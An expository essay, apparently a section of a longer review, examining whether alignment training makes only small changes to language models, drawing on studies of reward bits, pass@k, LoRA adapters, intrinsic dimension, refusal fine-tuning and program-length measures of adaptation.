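Tan and colleagues then planted information that the model could not work out. The new task was to read one field from a personnel record in the prompt, but some questions asked for a secret code that appeared only in the training answer. SFT stored 92% of the bits in random two-digit codes, which hold 6.6 bits each, and 60% of the bits in eight-digit identifiers. GRPO stored none of either. For a two-digit code planted 64 times, GRPO sampled 1,536 answers, and at most 10 matched the code. The number of bits needed to encode the code matched 10 times fell by only 0.48, compared with 0.10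 for codes never matched, and it stayed above the number needed for a blind guess. GRPO never sampled a correct eight-digit identifier.

GRPO stored 57 bits about the additions, although the reward only marked each response right or wrong. It could do so because the model supplies the content of the answer and the reward selects it. The reward multiplies S, which depends on the whole response, so when a response earns a positive advantage, the update raises the probability of the full string of tokens. A model that gives the correct sum a probability of 0.7 samples it repeatedly, receives a reward for that exact string each time, and may end up giving it a probability of 0.99.

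Singling out an answer that a model gives with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, but the model needs about 1/p samples to produce it once. A two-digit code takes 6.6 bits and about 100 samples, while an eight-digit identifier takes 26.6 bits and about 100 million samples. Each extra bit doubles the number of samples needed, whereas a single demonstration supplies all the bits at once. Reward training should therefore easily bring out a disposition that appears in one response out of fifty, but it has almost no chance of finding one that depends on forty unlikely choices in a row unless developers also reward intermediate steps.

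### Few bits, well aimed

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord uses this kind of count to question whether reinforcement learning can advance AI as far as pretraining did. Ord estimates that pretraining supplies about 3 bits per token for most of its length. A reasoning episode of more than 10,000 tokens supplies at most 1 bit, or less than 0.0001 bits per token, and a long agentic task might take a million tokens. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning supplies 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining. A reward that scores partial success could in principle supply more, up to 32 bits for a 32-bit number, but Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

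Ord's count concerns the computation each episode takes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adds in *bits per sample* that most episodes supply less than one bit, because the success rate is far from one half. Patel assumes that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation, so rewards are informative only during a small final part of the computation. Patel thinks this explains why reinforcement learning seems only to bring out abilities that the pretrained model already has. A model that succeeded too rarely at the start would have had almost nothing to learn from.

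Patel's comparison contains an error, though it doesn't affect the conclusion. The curves show a reward supplying more information than the correct answer whenever the model succeeds more than half the time. A reward can't supply more, because anyone who knows the correct answer also knows whether a guess was right. For example, if a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, learning the correct one supplies 1.49 bits on average, while learning only whether a sampled guess was right supplies 0.91.

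Reinforcement learning often produces large gains within a few hundred updates, when pretraining would have made little progress. This is hard to reconcile with the inefficiency argument. The text of the responses does not account for the advantage, because fine-tuning a model on its own successful responses usually does worse than policy gradients on the same kind of response, even though it provides a loss on every token.

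The most likely explanation is that the bits are about different things. Pretraining teaches a model to predict every token, including, in Ord's example, the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, while a reward depends only on success at the task. Patel accepts that the bits from rewards are far more valuable, and Ord concedes that this could make the raw count much less important. Morris and colleagues propose that SFT has to store useful structure and irrelevant detail alike, because nothing in a demonstration marks which of its features matter. Under reinforcement learning, in their account, features that help to earn the reward keep appearing in rewarded responses, while the rest vary at random and cancel out. Their results fit this, because rewards improved a model's maths through adapters too small for SFT to use well, as the next section describes.

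A few bits can also have a large effect because a small change in a model's weights can change its behaviour a lot. Suppose a model opens its answer to some kind of request with a refusal one time in 1,000. Adding 7 to the raw score of the refusal's opening token multiplies its odds by e⁷, or about 1,100, so the model now refuses about half the time and would seem to a user like a different kind of assistant. The model already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so only the opening token's score has to change.

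This reply leaves much of Ord and Patel's argument intact. Rewards work when the desired behaviour lies a few bits away from the base model, and they could never teach a language from nothing. Developers therefore often add a stage of mid-training on text that resembles the target tasks, so that the model succeeds often enough for rewards to be informative. Premise 1 still holds, but it does not follow that a training signal of a few kilobytes can make only small changes in how a model acts.

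Ord suspects that because reward supplies so few bits, models will become very skilled at the rewarded tasks and improve little elsewhere. This matters for alignment because a disposition has to hold across many situations. If Ord is right, rewarding honesty on a few kinds of question should not produce general honesty unless the base model already associates those answers with a broader trait. Broad effects from narrow rewards would then be evidence that training had selected an existing trait rather than built a new one.

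### Whether rewards take a model beyond its base

A few bits of reward might still teach a model something that the base model could not do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving the base and trained models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If reinforcement learning teaches new skills, the trained model should stay ahead when both get hundreds of tries.

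It mostly did not. Across maths, coding and visual reasoning, the trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, during GRPO training on competition maths problems.

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
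|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a hard American school competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and a trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found at least one valid solution for most of them. They also tested an existing model that had learned from long solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@k stayed well above its base model's at every k. This agrees with the bit count, since a written solution can carry thousands of bits that the model lacked, while a reward carries at most one.

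In the paper's figures, one of the six algorithms, Reinforce++, is a small exception to this pattern. At k = 256 it finished about half a percentage point ahead of the base model on all three sets of problems. That is too little to show new abilities, but it means that the range does not have to shrink.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that pass@256 would fall even if the model were learning new things. A model that solves a problem in 1 of 8 samples is, at that rate, practically certain to solve it within 256 tries. Further training on that problem therefore cannot raise pass@256 and can only make the model favour the solutions it already prefers. Most updates in standard training are on such problems. In their run, 15 further passes through the data raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from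 75.2% to 70.6%.

The same team then updated the model only on problems where all 8 samples failed. Because a wrong answer scores −1, a group of failures can still push the model away from what it has tried. This training raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Even standard training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, though it lost more problems that the base model had solved. These results are the best evidence against Yue and colleagues' stronger conclusion, but 256 failures don't prove that a model cannot solve a problem. A model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so some of these gains may come from very rare solutions that training made common.

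Model size may matter too. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reproduced the crossing on AIME with a 7-billion-parameter model, whose base version caught up with the trained one at k = 64. With 32 billion parameters, the trained model stayed ahead at every k. But Yue and colleagues had found a 32-billion-parameter base model beating its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128 on another benchmark, so size alone doesn't determine the outcome. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a base model with a trillion parameters. The range of problems it could solve grew at first, and then a much longer phase made it more reliable within that range. They describe the early growth as unlocking dormant pathways, which is closer to selecting existing abilities than to constructing new ones.

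When a task has many steps, it is harder to distinguish learning a new skill from performing existing skills more reliably. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 attempts, so a test that allows 256 attempts (pass@256) would almost always record the problem as unsolvable. If training on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model succeeds about once in 13 attempts. It can then solve a problem that the base model almost never solved, without having learned any new kind of step. Gains may also arrive late in training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that models trained with rewards on families of synthetic coding problems can show grokking, a sudden jump to general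 success after a long period without it.

Several researchers who accept Yue and colleagues' finding look to sources other than the reward for new abilities. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that better training can prevent the loss of rare correct solutions, but that adding new ones takes other methods, such as learning from a stronger model, search or tools. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated sampling to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses rewards to consolidate what the model has learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for base models from three families.

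In all these studies, nobody knows exactly what the base models had seen in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025; a different Yue) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by pretraining small models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic stories that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. On problems of that length, training with rewards raised pass@1 but did not change pass@128, as in the work on real models. On longer problems, training with rewards on stories of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by as much as 42%, so both camps can be right about the models they tested.

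A further experiment varied the share of pretraining examples that used a new setting, such as a school when most of the stories were about a zoo. The pretraining examples in the new setting were all simple, while the later reward training included problems of up to 20 operations in it. Reward training failed to transfer the skill to the new setting when these examples made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, but at 1% it succeeded even on the hardest problems. If dispositions behave like arithmetic, which remains to be tested, a trait that developers want to keep out of a model would have to be almost entirely absent from its pretraining text, because about 1% could be enough for later reward training to build on.

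## How few parameters a trained change needs

Premise 2 is that the effect of alignment training fits in few parameters. Researchers can test this by letting training adjust only a few numbers and comparing the result with ordinary fine-tuning, which changes every weight. They have made this comparison for image classifiers, language tasks and maths reasoning, and more recently for refusals and preferences.

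### What a low-rank adapter adds

Most of a language model's parameters are in large weight matrices. A matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns takes in a list of d_in numbers and produces a list of d_out numbers. LoRA freezes W and adds a correction:

W' = W + (α/r)BA.

Here r is the rank, B has d_out rows and r columns, A has r rows and d_in columns, and α is a constant that scales the correction. Training changes only A and B, so the adapter has r(d_in + d_out) parameters, while W has d_in × d_out. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. A rank-1 adapter for it has 8,192 parameters, about 2,000 times fewer, and a rank-32 adapter has 262,144, or 1.6% as many as the full matrix.

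Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original.

At rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b. For an input x, the adapter computes a·x, which measures how far x points in the direction a, and adds a proportional multiple of b to the output. One adapted matrix can therefore learn to shift the output in one direction in response to one feature of the input. A pretrained model may already have one direction that represents a dangerous request and another that leads to a refusal, and a rank-1 adapter could connect them. The adapter would not help much in a network without useful features.

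A large model has hundreds of these matrices, but the total number of adapter parameters is still small. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) reports that *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, fine-tuned GPT-3 with 37.7 million adapter parameters. That is 0.02% of the model's 175 billion parameters, and the results were as good as full fine-tuning or slightly better.

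### Intrinsic dimension

LoRA fixes the form of the change in advance. Intrinsic dimension is a more general measure, the smallest number of trainable directions in weight space that still reaches a set share of full performance. To estimate it, researchers write the model's weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz.

θ₀ is the list of D starting weights, z is a list of d trainable numbers that all start at zero, and P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns. Training adjusts only z, so the weights can move in only d directions, however large D is. The researchers repeat the training with larger values of d until the model does well enough.

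Li, Farkhoor and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) and explained it with a toy problem. The problem has 1,000 parameters, of which the first hundred must sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. There are only ten conditions, so ten random directions are enough to find a solution, and the other 990 dimensions are redundant.

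For real tasks, they counted a network as successful when it reached 90% of the performance of one trained in the ordinary way, because the number of directions needed to match the ordinary network exactly varied too much to be useful. They started every network from random weights, with no pretraining. Two years later, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the same test to pretrained language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. The table combines results from both papers.

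| Task | Starting weights | Parameters | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Random | 562 | 4 |
| Reading handwritten digits | Random | 199,210 | 750 |
| Playing the video game Pong | Random | 1.0 million | 6,000 |
| Classifying small photographs | Random | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| Memorising random labels for 50,000 digits | Random | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| Classifying photographs from ImageNet | Random | 1.2 million | Over 500,000 |
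| Judging whether two sentences mean the same | Pretrained (RoBERTa-Large) | 335 million | 207 |
| Judging whether two questions mean the same | Pretrained (RoBERTa-Large) | 335 million | 774 |

Just 207 numbers, which take up less than a kilobyte at four bytes each, can specialise RoBERTa-Large, a Facebook language model with hundreds of millions of parameters. The threshold is 90% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, which is lower than it sounds. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% on a two-way question, where guessing gives 50%, the threshold is 76.5%, or only about three-quarters of the gain over guessing.

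Training from random weights can also take few parameters, so a small number alone cannot show whether training selected an existing ability or built a new one. Learning to read digits from scratch took 750 parameters, about the same as training a pretrained model to compare questions, and a random network presumably contains no digit reader for training to select. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) trained networks from scratch to solve a physics problem and matched the full network's loss in a random subspace of only 10 dimensions, although training took longer.

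The number of directions needed seems to depend on how much the network has to learn that its structure doesn't already supply. Li and colleagues found that one network needed about 750 directions for the true digit labels and 190,000 for random ones, which have no pattern and have to be memorised. When they scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, a network designed to look for local shapes needed 1,400 directions instead of 290, because its design no longer suited the data. Network size had little effect. Across 20 networks whose parameter counts differed by a factor of 24, the number of directions needed varied by a factor of only 1.33.

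The better evidence that pretraining helps is that it lowers intrinsic dimension. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a smaller RoBERTa model and measured the intrinsic dimension of six language tasks every 10,000 updates. It fell steadily, even though the model never saw the tasks during pretraining. It was also lower for easier tasks and, across many existing models, tended to be lower for the larger ones. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret intrinsic dimension as the length of a description of the task for someone who already has the pretrained model. On this view, pretraining shortens the description of tasks in general. A defender of selection would expect this, but pretraining would also shorten the description of a new skill assembled from familiar parts.

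The measurements are estimates. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) notes that they depend on the chosen tolerance and on the training algorithm, which may fail to find a solution that exists in the subspace. In its experiments, networks with most of their weights deleted and the rest retrained often did well with fewer parameters than random directions required. Random directions are inefficient, so the true minimum is probably lower than the figures in the table.

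### How far a low-rank adapter can go

*LoRA Without Regret* gives the most careful comparison of adapters with full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with full fine-tuning and with adapters of ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate in each case. Adapters learn best at about ten times the learning rate that suits full fine-tuning, so a comparison at one shared rate would favour one method.

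For supervised training, Thinking Machines used Tulu 3, a collection of instruction-following examples, and part of OpenThoughts3, a collection of worked reasoning. Full fine-tuning and high-rank adapters lowered the loss at nearly the same pace. Lower-rank adapters kept pace at first and then learned more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner they slowed. Thinking Machines interprets the point where an adapter slows as the point where it runs out of capacity. The low-rank adapters kept lowering the loss after that, but each further reduction took more training.

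For demonstrations, premise 2 depends on the amount of data. A thousand examples should fit easily in a small adapter, while a very large instruction dataset may not. "Low rank" also covers a wide range of sizes. On Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-1 adapter on every layer has 0.04% as many parameters as the model, while a rank-256 adapter has 700 million, or nearly 9%.

An adapter's position matters as well as its size. A language model alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with MLP layers, which process each token's information separately and hold most of the parameters. The original LoRA work adapted only attention matrices, and many later papers did the same. Thinking Machines found that a rank-256 adapter on the attention layers, with 250 million parameters, did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the MLP layers, with 240 million. Adapting both did no better than adapting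 the MLP layers alone.

They tentatively explain this by how learning spreads from one example to another. A training step on one token changes the prediction for a second token to the extent that the two tokens' gradients point the same way. This overlap is a sum over all the weights, so the layers with the most weights contribute most to it. An adapter on those layers roughly reproduces the overlaps of full fine-tuning and so learns in roughly the same way, while an attention-only adapter leaves out most of the overlap. If a study finds a small adapter inadequate, the adapter may only have been in the wrong layers.

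Reinforcement learning needs far fewer parameters. On maths problems, rank-1 adapters reached the same final accuracy as full fine-tuning, as one would expect if each episode supplies at most one bit. Thinking Machines used Llama 3.1 8B for this test because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves maths, which would have made it harder to tell what reinforcement learning added. A larger experiment with Qwen3 8B gave nearly identical learning curves for adapters of different sizes and for full fine-tuning, including on AIME problems outside the training set. With both methods, the models began to write longer reasoning in which they checked their work and backtracked.

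### Thirteen parameters

The smallest ordinary LoRA adapter has rank 1, which still takes millions of parameters for a large model. Morris and colleagues devised TinyLoRA to use fewer.

They begin with a standard way of taking a matrix apart, the singular value decomposition. It rewrites W as a sum of pairs of directions, one that the matrix reads from its input and one that it writes to its output. Each pair has a strength, its singular value. TinyLoRA keeps only the r strongest pairs, with the output directions in a matrix U, the strengths in Σ and the input directions in V. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, froze these and trained only a small r by r matrix R between them:

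W' = W + UΣRVᵀ.

At rank 1, R is a single number, so LoRA-XS needs just one parameter for each adapted matrix. A model with 80 layers and seven adapted matrices in each would still need 560. TinyLoRA therefore builds R from a short list of trainable numbers v₁ to v_u and the same number of fixed random matrices P₁ to P_u:

R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u.

Many matrices can then share one list v. If they all share it, the whole model has only u trainable parameters, and u can be as small as 1. The change in every weight is linear in these numbers, so TinyLoRA has the same form as the intrinsic-dimension test, θ = θ₀ + Pz. However, TinyLoRA's directions come from the strongest existing directions in each matrix, while a purely random P is chosen without regard to them.

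The main experiment used GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 school maths word problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, scored 76% before the experiment's training. After reinforcement learning, it scored 91% with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120. Training just one parameter added about 4 points. With SFT, the model scored 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and SFT worked best with at least a million. The comparison is somewhat imperfect because SFT used answers from the dataset, while reinforcement learning used the model's own. Morris and colleagues note that SFT on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

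Thirteen parameters at two bytes each take up 208 bits. The training run sampled four answers to each problem on each of three passes, which produced about 90,000 rewards, or at most 90,000 bits. In this case the adapter is a far tighter limit than the reward signal.

However, the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K in the paper's other setup, which trained on harder maths problems and took its baseline from an earlier study. The difference between the two baselines presumably comes from the prompts or the scoring, so much of the 15-point gain in the first setup may have come from adapting to a format. The table gives results from the second setup, where the average covers GSM8K and five harder tests.

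| Parameters trained | GSM8K | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 55.2% |

Here 13 parameters added only 3.6 points on GSM8K, but across all six tests they achieved about two-thirds of the gain from full training, and 196 parameters achieved 87%. The main result is therefore sounder than the change of baseline might suggest, although it isn't primarily about GSM8K.

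Larger models needed fewer parameters to come close to full training, both in absolute number and as a share of the model. With 16 parameters, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 achieved 29% of its possible gain, less than half the share that the 7-billion version achieved with 13. Aghajanyan and colleagues had seen the same trend in much smaller models. If the trend continues, the footprint of alignment training will shrink as models grow, even if developers train for the same behaviour.

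Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only its style had to change, for instance by writing longer answers. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) propose nearly the same explanation in *Tina*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using LoRA and reinforcement learning, and its score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 7 problems out of 30 to 13, the same as a rival model that had all its parameters trained. They think the adapter quickly learned the format of good reasoning and left the model's knowledge unchanged. This is plausible because their starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, but that also limits what the result can show about ordinary base models.

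The number of parameters needed depends on the starting model. Llama models typically needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and with fewer than five they barely improved. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. They tested only maths, so their results don't show whether 13 parameters would be enough to change how a model writes fiction or treats a user in distress.

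### Refusals and preferences

Fewer studies have compared adapters with full fine-tuning on alignment itself, and the most direct test concerns refusals. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) fine-tuned three reasoning models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters that answered many harmful requests. The training data paired harmful requests with a short thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. They trained every weight in one version and only a rank-1 adapter on the MLP layers in the other. They then tested the models on maths, science and coding problems, and on 310 requests that violate typical usage policies, using another model to judge whether each response to those requests was safe.

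Full fine-tuning and the adapters both made the models much safer, to a similar degree. Full fine-tuning also made them noticeably worse at reasoning, while the adapters kept performance close to the original, with slight drops in some cases, such as the 14-billion-parameter model on coding. Raising the adapters' rank did not improve the balance between safety and reasoning. On the 14-billion-parameter model, a rank-1 adapter on one matrix in each of 16 middle layers did nearly as well as adapting all 48 layers, so training the model to refuse took little more than 16 pairs of vectors.

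Full fine-tuning changed the weights in many directions, although the new behaviour needed only one per matrix. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squares of a matrix's singular values divided by the square of the largest. It is 1 when the change lies along a single direction and rises as the change spreads out. In most layers it was between 40 and 100. The footprint of a normal training run can therefore be much larger than the behaviour requires.

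They also analysed a simplified linear model to show why a small adapter might do less damage. Suppose the new task needs rank r_ft and the adapter has a higher rank r. The loss on the old task is then at most about

C × (r − r_ft) / (stable rank of the old task),

where C is the loss from learning nothing at all. With four ranks to spare, the bound is 26% of C if the old task has a stable rank of 15.5 but only 3% if it has a stable rank of 118.5. Complex abilities should therefore tolerate a clumsy adapter better than simple ones. In line with this, LoRA gave no good balance between safety and usefulness on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, where the ability at stake was following instructions rather than reasoning. That model was also much smaller than the others, and small models need more trained parameters, so size may explain the failure just as well.

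Refusal is probably an easy case, because earlier work cited by Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that a single direction in a model's internal activity can control whether it refuses. Their test also left out jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, so it does not show whether the adapter's refusals would withstand them as well as those from full fine-tuning.

For preference training, *BA-DPO* (2026) directly compares an adapter with full fine-tuning in numbers. The paper studies how DPO amplifies a bias in preference data and proposes a corrected version of DPO. Before using adapters on larger models, it checked that a rank-32 adapter behaved like full fine-tuning on a model with half a billion parameters. The two columns show two measures of the bias.

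| Method | Bias after ordinary DPO | Share of bias removed by corrected DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.96 and 0.99 | 90% and 79% |
| Rank-32 adapter | 0.95 and 0.99 | 93% and 84% |

The adapter reproduced both the unwanted effect of preference training and its cure. It did so at ten times the learning rate used for full fine-tuning, which agrees with Thinking Machines' results. At forty times the rate, the bias after ordinary DPO was even higher. The experiment used one small model and one random seed, and a rank-32 adapter is not tiny for a small model. On a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, it has 64,000 parameters, 6% as many as the matrix.

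The middle layers seem to matter most for preferences too. Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, compared adapters with the same number of parameters on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Adapters in a block of middle layers predicted unseen preferences better than adapters spread over the whole model. The benefit to the models' answers was less consistent, so a lower preference loss did not reliably mean better answers.

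These results support premise 2 for refusals and, less firmly, for preferences. The section on whether changes in character are selected or built discusses adapters that change a model's character more broadly.

### Equal scores, different weights

A model with an adapter and a fully fine-tuned model can get the same score and still differ. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) used singular value decomposition to compare the strongest directions in each weight matrix before and after training. Full fine-tuning mostly kept the original directions and adjusted them slightly. LoRA often added strong new directions, called intruder dimensions, that resembled none of the originals. The researchers found them in a small language model that had learned six classification tasks and in 7-billion-parameter Llama models that had learned maths, code or instruction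 following.

Across training runs on one classification task, the models with more new directions (intruder dimensions) had lost more of their ability to predict pretraining text (correlation 0.97). To test whether the intruders were the cause, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest one in each matrix. In a Llama 2 model trained on maths, cutting them to 30% of their size undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse.

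In most single rounds of training, LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning. But when the researchers trained the small language model on six tasks in a row, merging the adapter into the weights after each task, intruder dimensions accumulated. The LoRA models then lost their earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned one, especially at low rank. This could matter for alignment because developers who train a model for safety and then for other purposes also train it in several rounds.

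The intruder dimensions disappeared in a maths model with an adapter of rank 2,048. On a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, such an adapter has 16.8 million parameters, as many as the matrix itself, so the adapter that changed the weights in the same way as full fine-tuning was no smaller than the matrix it adapted.

Defenders of low-rank training can partly answer this objection, because users care about behaviour rather than singular vectors. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested whether training harmed a model's existing reasoning ability, and adapters harmed it less than full fine-tuning did. The adapters' changes also overlapped less with the original weights, which they suggest explains the difference. Shuttleworth and colleagues instead attribute forgetting to directions unlike the original ones, so the two papers disagree about the mechanism, though both find less damage from LoRA after a single round.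 The choice of scaling constant, α, could also matter. Shuttleworth and colleagues saw fewer intruders and less forgetting when α was twice the rank than when they fixed it at 8.

For premise 2, the experiments with refusals and rewards support the reply that some small change can produce the trained behaviour, but they don't establish what ordinary alignment training does to a model. When a developer trains all the weights, an adapter that matches the measured behaviour shows only that a smaller change can produce it. The adapted model and the fully trained one may act differently in situations that nobody tested.

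The intruder dimensions also complicate the link between a small change and selection. If selection left a trace in the weights, one might expect it to reuse existing directions, but full fine-tuning did this more than LoRA. A new direction in the weights also need not be a new mechanism, since it may connect two features the model already had. The size of a change and its novelty in the weight matrices are therefore not enough to determine what kind of change it is.

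## Measuring adaptation by the shortest program that achieves it

A thousand demonstrations and an adapter of 13 parameters are both small, but one is counted in examples and the other in weights, so their sizes can't be compared directly to tell which adds more to a model. A well-written prompt can also change what a model does, without any training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put all three on one scale by treating each as part of a computer program that makes the base model do a task, and measuring the program's length in bits.

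### Task complexity

They define a task T by its possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule that scores answers. In school maths the inputs are word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average over inputs drawn with those probabilities. The complexity of the task at performance δ is

C(T_δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T.

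A program that solves 90% of word problems from nothing has to parse English, plan the steps and calculate, so it is presumably enormous. It can be much shorter if it may read the weights θ of a language model, which do not count towards its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can read θ.

The difference is the information that the model holds about the task at that level of performance:

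I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

If the shortest program for a task were a billion bits long without access to the model and 5,000 bits long with it, the model would hold 999,995,000 bits of information about the task. The difference cannot be negative, because a program with access to the model can ignore it. Apart from a small constant, the difference cannot exceed the compressed size of the weights, because a program without access to the model can include the compressed weights.

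In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many tasks with a high C(T_δ) have a low C(T_δ | θ) when θ is a good pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide how few bits count as superficial or how high a score counts as good, so they report the best score they found at each program length.

These quantities are based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, and like it they cannot be computed in general. A shorter program might still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever stop and give good answers. Researchers can only look for programs that work, so every measured length is an upper bound. A working program of 5,000 bits proves that the complexity is at most 5,000 bits, but 500 might be enough. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to tighten their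 bounds with a program that stored a few training examples and some numbers to weight their effects. It did no better than the simpler programs, and they could not tell whether their bounds were already close to the true values or the idea was a poor one.

Upper bounds on program length are enough to show that a short program can adapt a model to a task. Measuring I(T_δ; θ), the information the model holds about the task, also requires the length of the shortest program that works without any model. Nobody has a usable estimate of that length, so I(T_δ; θ) has been defined but not yet measured.

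### Data, adapters and prompts as programs

A program built from data contains compressed training examples. It loads the base model, uses the model's predictions to decode a batch of examples, takes a training step on them, and repeats this for each remaining batch. It then answers the test questions with the fine-tuned model. Text that the model predicts well takes few bits to store.

A program built from an adapter contains the trained numbers, normally at 16 bits each. One variant, Bayesian-LoRA, also learns the rank and the number of bits per number that each layer needs. A program built from a prompt contains compressed instructions or worked examples, which it decodes and places before every question. The Python script that does this also counts toward the program's length, and takes 3,704 bits in the prompt programs.

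The program's length does not include the work of finding it. An adapter trained on 395,000 maths examples adds only its own size in bits to that length, so a short program can take a great deal of computation to find.

The common scale corrects at least one earlier estimate. Other researchers had compressed the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base to about 1 bit per parameter, and took this as evidence that fine-tuning adds little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that for a model with 3 billion parameters this is still 3 billion bits, while their whole set of maths training examples compresses to about 30 million bits. A program that contains the compressed examples and reruns the training therefore needs only about a hundredth of the space.

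### How short the programs were

The experiments used three open models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters and Olmo3 with 7 and 32 billion, taken from the end of the main stage of pretraining. The tasks were GSM8K, translation from English to French, and IFEval, which gives instructions such as "use only lowercase" that a computer can check were followed.

The base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. The shortest programs mostly came from prompting. If this one did too, the script accounts for 3,704 of the bits and the compressed prompt for about 650. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score from 22.63 to 34.43. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

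Training on a few examples gave the best results at medium program lengths, and adapters were best at the longest. Further gains soon took many more bits. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with about 1.2 million bits, but the last 6 points took about 275 times as many bits as all the earlier ones. Even the longest programs barely improved on that score.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also ran the search on untrained weights. This control matters because a small change to random weights can also be enough to learn a task, as it was for reading digits. The table gives the best score any program reached and, where they report it, the approximate program length at which scores stopped rising.

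| Weights | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, random | 1.1% | 26.6% |
| Olmo3-7B, pretrained | 67.6% (5 million bits) | 68.5% (25 million bits) |
| SmolLM3, pretrained | 58.4% (50 billion bits) | 49.6% |
| SmolLM3, post-trained | 82.8% (10,000 bits) | 70.5% (10,000 bits) |

None of the programs could make an untrained network solve school maths problems. Some could make it follow a quarter of the IFEval instructions, presumably because even meaningless text can satisfy a rule such as avoiding commas. The ability to do these tasks clearly depends on pretraining.

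The base models' best scores required programs much longer than the headline figures, from about 600 kilobytes to 6 gigabytes. The longest, for SmolLM3 on GSM8K, is about the size of the model's 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each. No shorter program was found for that score, so the adaptation in effect replaced the whole model and does not support premise 2.

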